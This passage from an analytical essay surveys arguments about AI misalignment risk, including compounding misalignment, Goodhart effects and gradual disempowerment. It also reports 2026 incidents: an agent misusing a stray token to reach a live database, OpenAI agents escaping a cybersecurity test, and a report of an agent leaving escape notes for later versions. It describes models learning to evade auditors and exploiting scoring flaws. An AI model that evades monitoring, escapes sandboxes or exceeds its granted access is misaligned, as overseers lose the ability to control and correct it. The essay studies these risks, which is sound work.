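Barak is more hopeful because of what models can already do. An OpenAI model recently refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and even a summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. Barak argues that models can therefore carry out long plans and that this has not made them schemers. The example offers limited reassurance, because a model can pursue a proof without doing anything its supervisors would forbid. Dragan's fourth step arises only when oversight interferes with the goal. A better test would be a long task in which avoiding supervision would improve the model's results.

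Barak takes seriously the risk that models will help to build their own successors. He expects misalignment to grow or shrink as this continues, since it is unlikely to stay exactly level. Suppose a test of the first model turns up 100 violations. After ten generations, the same test would turn up about 260 if misalignment grew by 10 per cent each generation, and about 35 if it shrank by 10 per cent. After one generation, the expected numbers would be 110 and 90, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Barak thinks developers can make misalignment shrink with enough effort and investment, but he says this "remains to be seen".

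### Repairs that only appear to work

When developers discover a failure, they usually train the model not to repeat it. But they can penalise only the failures they catch, and the model may learn to avoid being caught.

A hypothetical company uses an AI system to manage payments. The system makes 100 improper payments a month, and auditors catch 80 of them. The company trains the system on these cases, and the next month the auditors catch eight. If the system has become more honest about all payments, it still makes about ten improper ones. If it has only learned which payments auditors check, it still makes at least 28, because the 20 that auditors missed before continue. The company's chart of incidents looks the same in both cases. In the worst case, people see reported incidents fall, trust AI systems with more and more of the economy and the armed forces, and discover the problem when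 they can no longer do anything about it.

Some protections don't depend on the auditors. People who lose money tend to complain. A company can also separate planning from action by having the system propose payments and a person or a simpler program approve them. But such checks slow the work down, and a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to drop them once the system seems reliable. The scenario is most plausible when there is no obvious victim to complain. It also has some experimental support, since fine-tuned models have passed standard tests and then misbehaved when a question resembled their faulty training.

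Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more generally in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can't know when to stop optimizing. Even if an objective left nothing out, no trained model would satisfy it exactly, because the model's capacity, data and computing time are all limited. There is therefore always a gap between a system's score and its true value. Mathematical results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka suggest that selecting for a higher score keeps helping if very large true values are more common than very large gaps, but eventually becomes useless or harmful if very large gaps are more common.

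An invented example shows how this can happen. A developer chooses among 100,000 possible versions of a system. Ten thousand are good and have both a score and a true value of 10. Another 100 exploit a flaw in the scoring and do damage, so they have a score of 50 and a true value of −50. The rest have zero for both.

| Versions the developer keeps | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
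| All of them | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Best-scoring 10% | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Best-scoring 1% | 14 | 4 |
| Best-scoring 0.1% | 50 | −50 |

Keeping a smaller share of the top-scoring versions raises their average true value at first and then sharply lowers it, while their average score keeps rising. If only ten versions exploited the flaw, the top-scoring 0.1 per cent would still have an average true value of 4, and the sharp drop would come only with stricter selection. The developer doesn't know how many versions exploit the flaw and so can't tell from the scores when stricter selection will start to lower the true value.

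Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need to limit optimisation, for example by stopping training early or restricting the size of the model. They acknowledge, however, that the mathematical results cover only particular statistical distributions, and they cite philosophers who dispute instrumental convergence, on which the paper's prediction of lost control depends. If developers can't locate the turning point, they also can't know how far below it to set the limit.

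Developers can also look at more than the score. In the example, anyone who examined the best-scoring 1 per cent of versions would find that one in ten was exploiting the flaw. People can recognise bad advice when they see its results, even though they often can't write a formula for good advice. Being unable to locate the turning point in advance is therefore most serious for systems that people can't inspect, or whose first bad result can't be undone.

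### Many small harms without a single disaster

All these arguments concern the point at which one failure gets out of hand. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes this "decisive" kind of existential risk from an "accumulative" kind, in which AI gradually makes societies more vulnerable and wears down their political and economic institutions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe her distinction in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Jan Kulveit and colleagues have a related idea, gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over institutions as AI systems take over the work those institutions used to need people for.

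Barak thinks that if the arrival of very capable AI goes badly, the cause will probably be a combination of this sort, which he calls a "hot mess". In one example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their richest customers. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government restricts new models to laboratories and national security. China begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first. Barak compares this to the First World War, which became far longer and larger than any participant intended.

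People also repair damage, though, so harms do not automatically accumulate. Suppose that each year AI failures do ten units of damage to public institutions and people repair half of the outstanding damage. The damage will level off at 20 units. If they repair only a tenth, it will level off at 100.

The outcome changes if damage makes repair harder. Suppose people repair half the damage each year when there is very little of it, but that share falls by one percentage point for each unit left unrepaired. With six new units a year, the damage still levels off at 20. With seven, it keeps growing, so a small increase in yearly harm can turn a tolerable situation into a collapse without any unusual event.

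Evidence for the accumulation argument would come from failures that weaken people's ability to correct later ones. A thousand deleted databases don't weaken anyone's ability to make backups, and may encourage people to make them. Abuse on Facebook in Myanmar did weaken the means of correction, because activists and minorities began to censor themselves. Damage to courts, journalism, elections or trust in evidence would have a similar effect. So far the accumulation argument describes a possible mechanism, and nobody has shown that AI failures are damaging such institutions faster than people can repair them.

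Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to worsen inequality, weaken the free press and make surveillance easier, mainly because people and organisations will use it to advance their own interests. They regard these effects as extremely serious but unlikely to threaten human survival.

### Slow adoption and ordinary safety practice

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society as electricity and the internet did, greatly but over decades. A laboratory can improve a model in months. Turning it into products takes longer, and people and organisations take longer still to change how they work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

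They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the sepsis. Experiences like this make hospitals and regulators cautious.

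This caution is central to their answer to Dragan. They argue that a system has to prove itself on less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A deceptive system could pass these early tests, but they consider deception an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, and improvements in AI make deception easier to detect. In their view, the main defences belong outside the model, in secure networks and limits on access.

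Two incidents in 2026 raise problems for this view. PocketOS's agent got access to the live database through a stray token, without the company ever deciding that it had earned that trust. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which is when developers are supposed to find out whether a system can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers little protection from a model that breaks out while its developer is still evaluating it.

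A defender of their position can answer that ordinary safety practice would have prevented both events. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes this argument about the July attack in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering and thinks talk of autonomous machines helps the company avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful.

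She is probably right that better engineering would have contained these agents, but containment depends on whether companies actually do that engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that markets reward safety, since Uber and Cruise had poor safety records and fell behind while the more careful Waymo succeeded. They also point out that this didn't happen with social media, because people can trace a crash to a car far more easily than they can trace a social problem to a feed. AI agents seem to fall somewhere in between, since it is easy to trace a deleted database to an agent but hard to trace slightly worse decisions across a million offices.

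Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements resolved the question. The comparison supports gathering evidence, as they recommend, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk in the meantime. Astronomers kept watching the asteroid even though it might miss.

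### Living with some misalignment

Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, start from the premise that full alignment is impossible. People disagree about values, values change, and designers can't encode all of them. Trying to get as close as possible is not enough either, because even a closely aligned system may sometimes do something unacceptable. They therefore ask when the remaining risk is acceptable, and set three conditions:

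- The risk is limited. This depends on how likely and severe the harm is, and also on how many people it could reach, whether they could reverse it, and whether small harms could add up.
- The risk is justified to the people who bear it, who need protection or compensation if things go wrong.
- People can revise the judgement when circumstances change.

Van Lier and colleagues use the way people live with animals as a model for introducing robots that keep learning. A dog doesn't share human values, and its owner can't predict everything it will do. But its body and its history limit what it can do, so people have learned to manage it with leads, fences and licences. With a robot, developers would first make clear what it can and can't do. Experts would then decide where it may work, and an organisation such as a museum or hospital would try it under supervision before anyone could take one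 home. At each stage people could stop or go back.

Stepwise introduction would have helped in several earlier cases. Facebook, for example, grew in Myanmar long before it had enough people who could read the posts. The conditions are also stricter than the word "acceptable" suggests. The PocketOS agent would have failed the first, because its token let it do large and possibly irreversible damage. It would arguably have failed the second too, because the rental firms' customers bore part of the risk and had no say in it.

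The comparison with animals is much less convincing for software. Unlike a dog, an agent can copy itself or pass a new trick to hundreds of others within hours, and a single fault can make 10,000 copies misbehave on the same day. People can judge roughly what a robot can reach by looking at its body, but an agent's reach depends on which passwords and connections it finds. Van Lier and colleagues leave systems based on language models to future work. Their approach could be extended by giving agents artificial limits in place of a body, such as narrow permissions and a cap on the number of running copies, but the July break-in shows how easily an agent can get past a poorly built limit.

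### Whether small failures work as warnings

Those who expect failures to stay contained mostly assume that people will learn from the small ones. That requires someone to notice a small failure, recognise the larger one it points to, and make a change that would prevent it.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, tested this before the July attack. In April and June 2025 it ran exercises in which participants had to deal with a loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do, according to the institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. OpenAI's handling of the June 2026 alert suggests that the lag persisted a year later. The institute has since set out a scale of warning levels, from 0 for normal operation to 5 for a fundamental compromise of the means of control. Agreeing on such a scale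 beforehand could help, because people easily explain away a warning once it has arrived.

Commentators drew different lessons from the July attack. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that it had been bound to happen and exposed a blind spot in AI policy. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that the test itself was "totally normal" but the models had become more powerful. He expects people to look back on the incident as a turning point. If the models' power is the problem, companies will have to rethink tests they have run for years. Khlaaf saw a failure of engineering instead, and if she is right, the remedy is a better sandbox.

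*On the Loose* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the incident as an early case of AI that has "gone rogue", but emphasises that the models themselves never left OpenAI's computers. The incident is therefore a warning about agents that get out of a test, and only indirectly about agents that nobody can switch off.

People who could act on warning signs may never learn of them. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report, based on anonymous sources, that one of OpenAI's agents had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. One source said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters couldn't establish whether any of this was linked to the July attack. If the accounts are accurate, OpenAI had evidence of more serious behaviour than outsiders knew about.

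Small failures have nonetheless changed what companies do. Examples include the stock exchanges' automatic pauses, Railway's 48-hour recovery period and OpenAI's two training pauses. Anthropic disclosed its own models' breaches two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. The timing doesn't prove that the announcement led to the disclosure, but a company that reads about a competitor's accident has a good reason to check its own records.

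The companies directly involved made most of these changes after the damage, to address the kind of failure that had just occurred. OpenAI needed a second pause, which shows that even a disruptive response can leave a similar gap open. The changes mostly make failures easier to stop or reverse. They do little about how long customers leave agents unattended or how much they let the agents access, and a small, easily repaired failure gives customers little reason to cut back on either.
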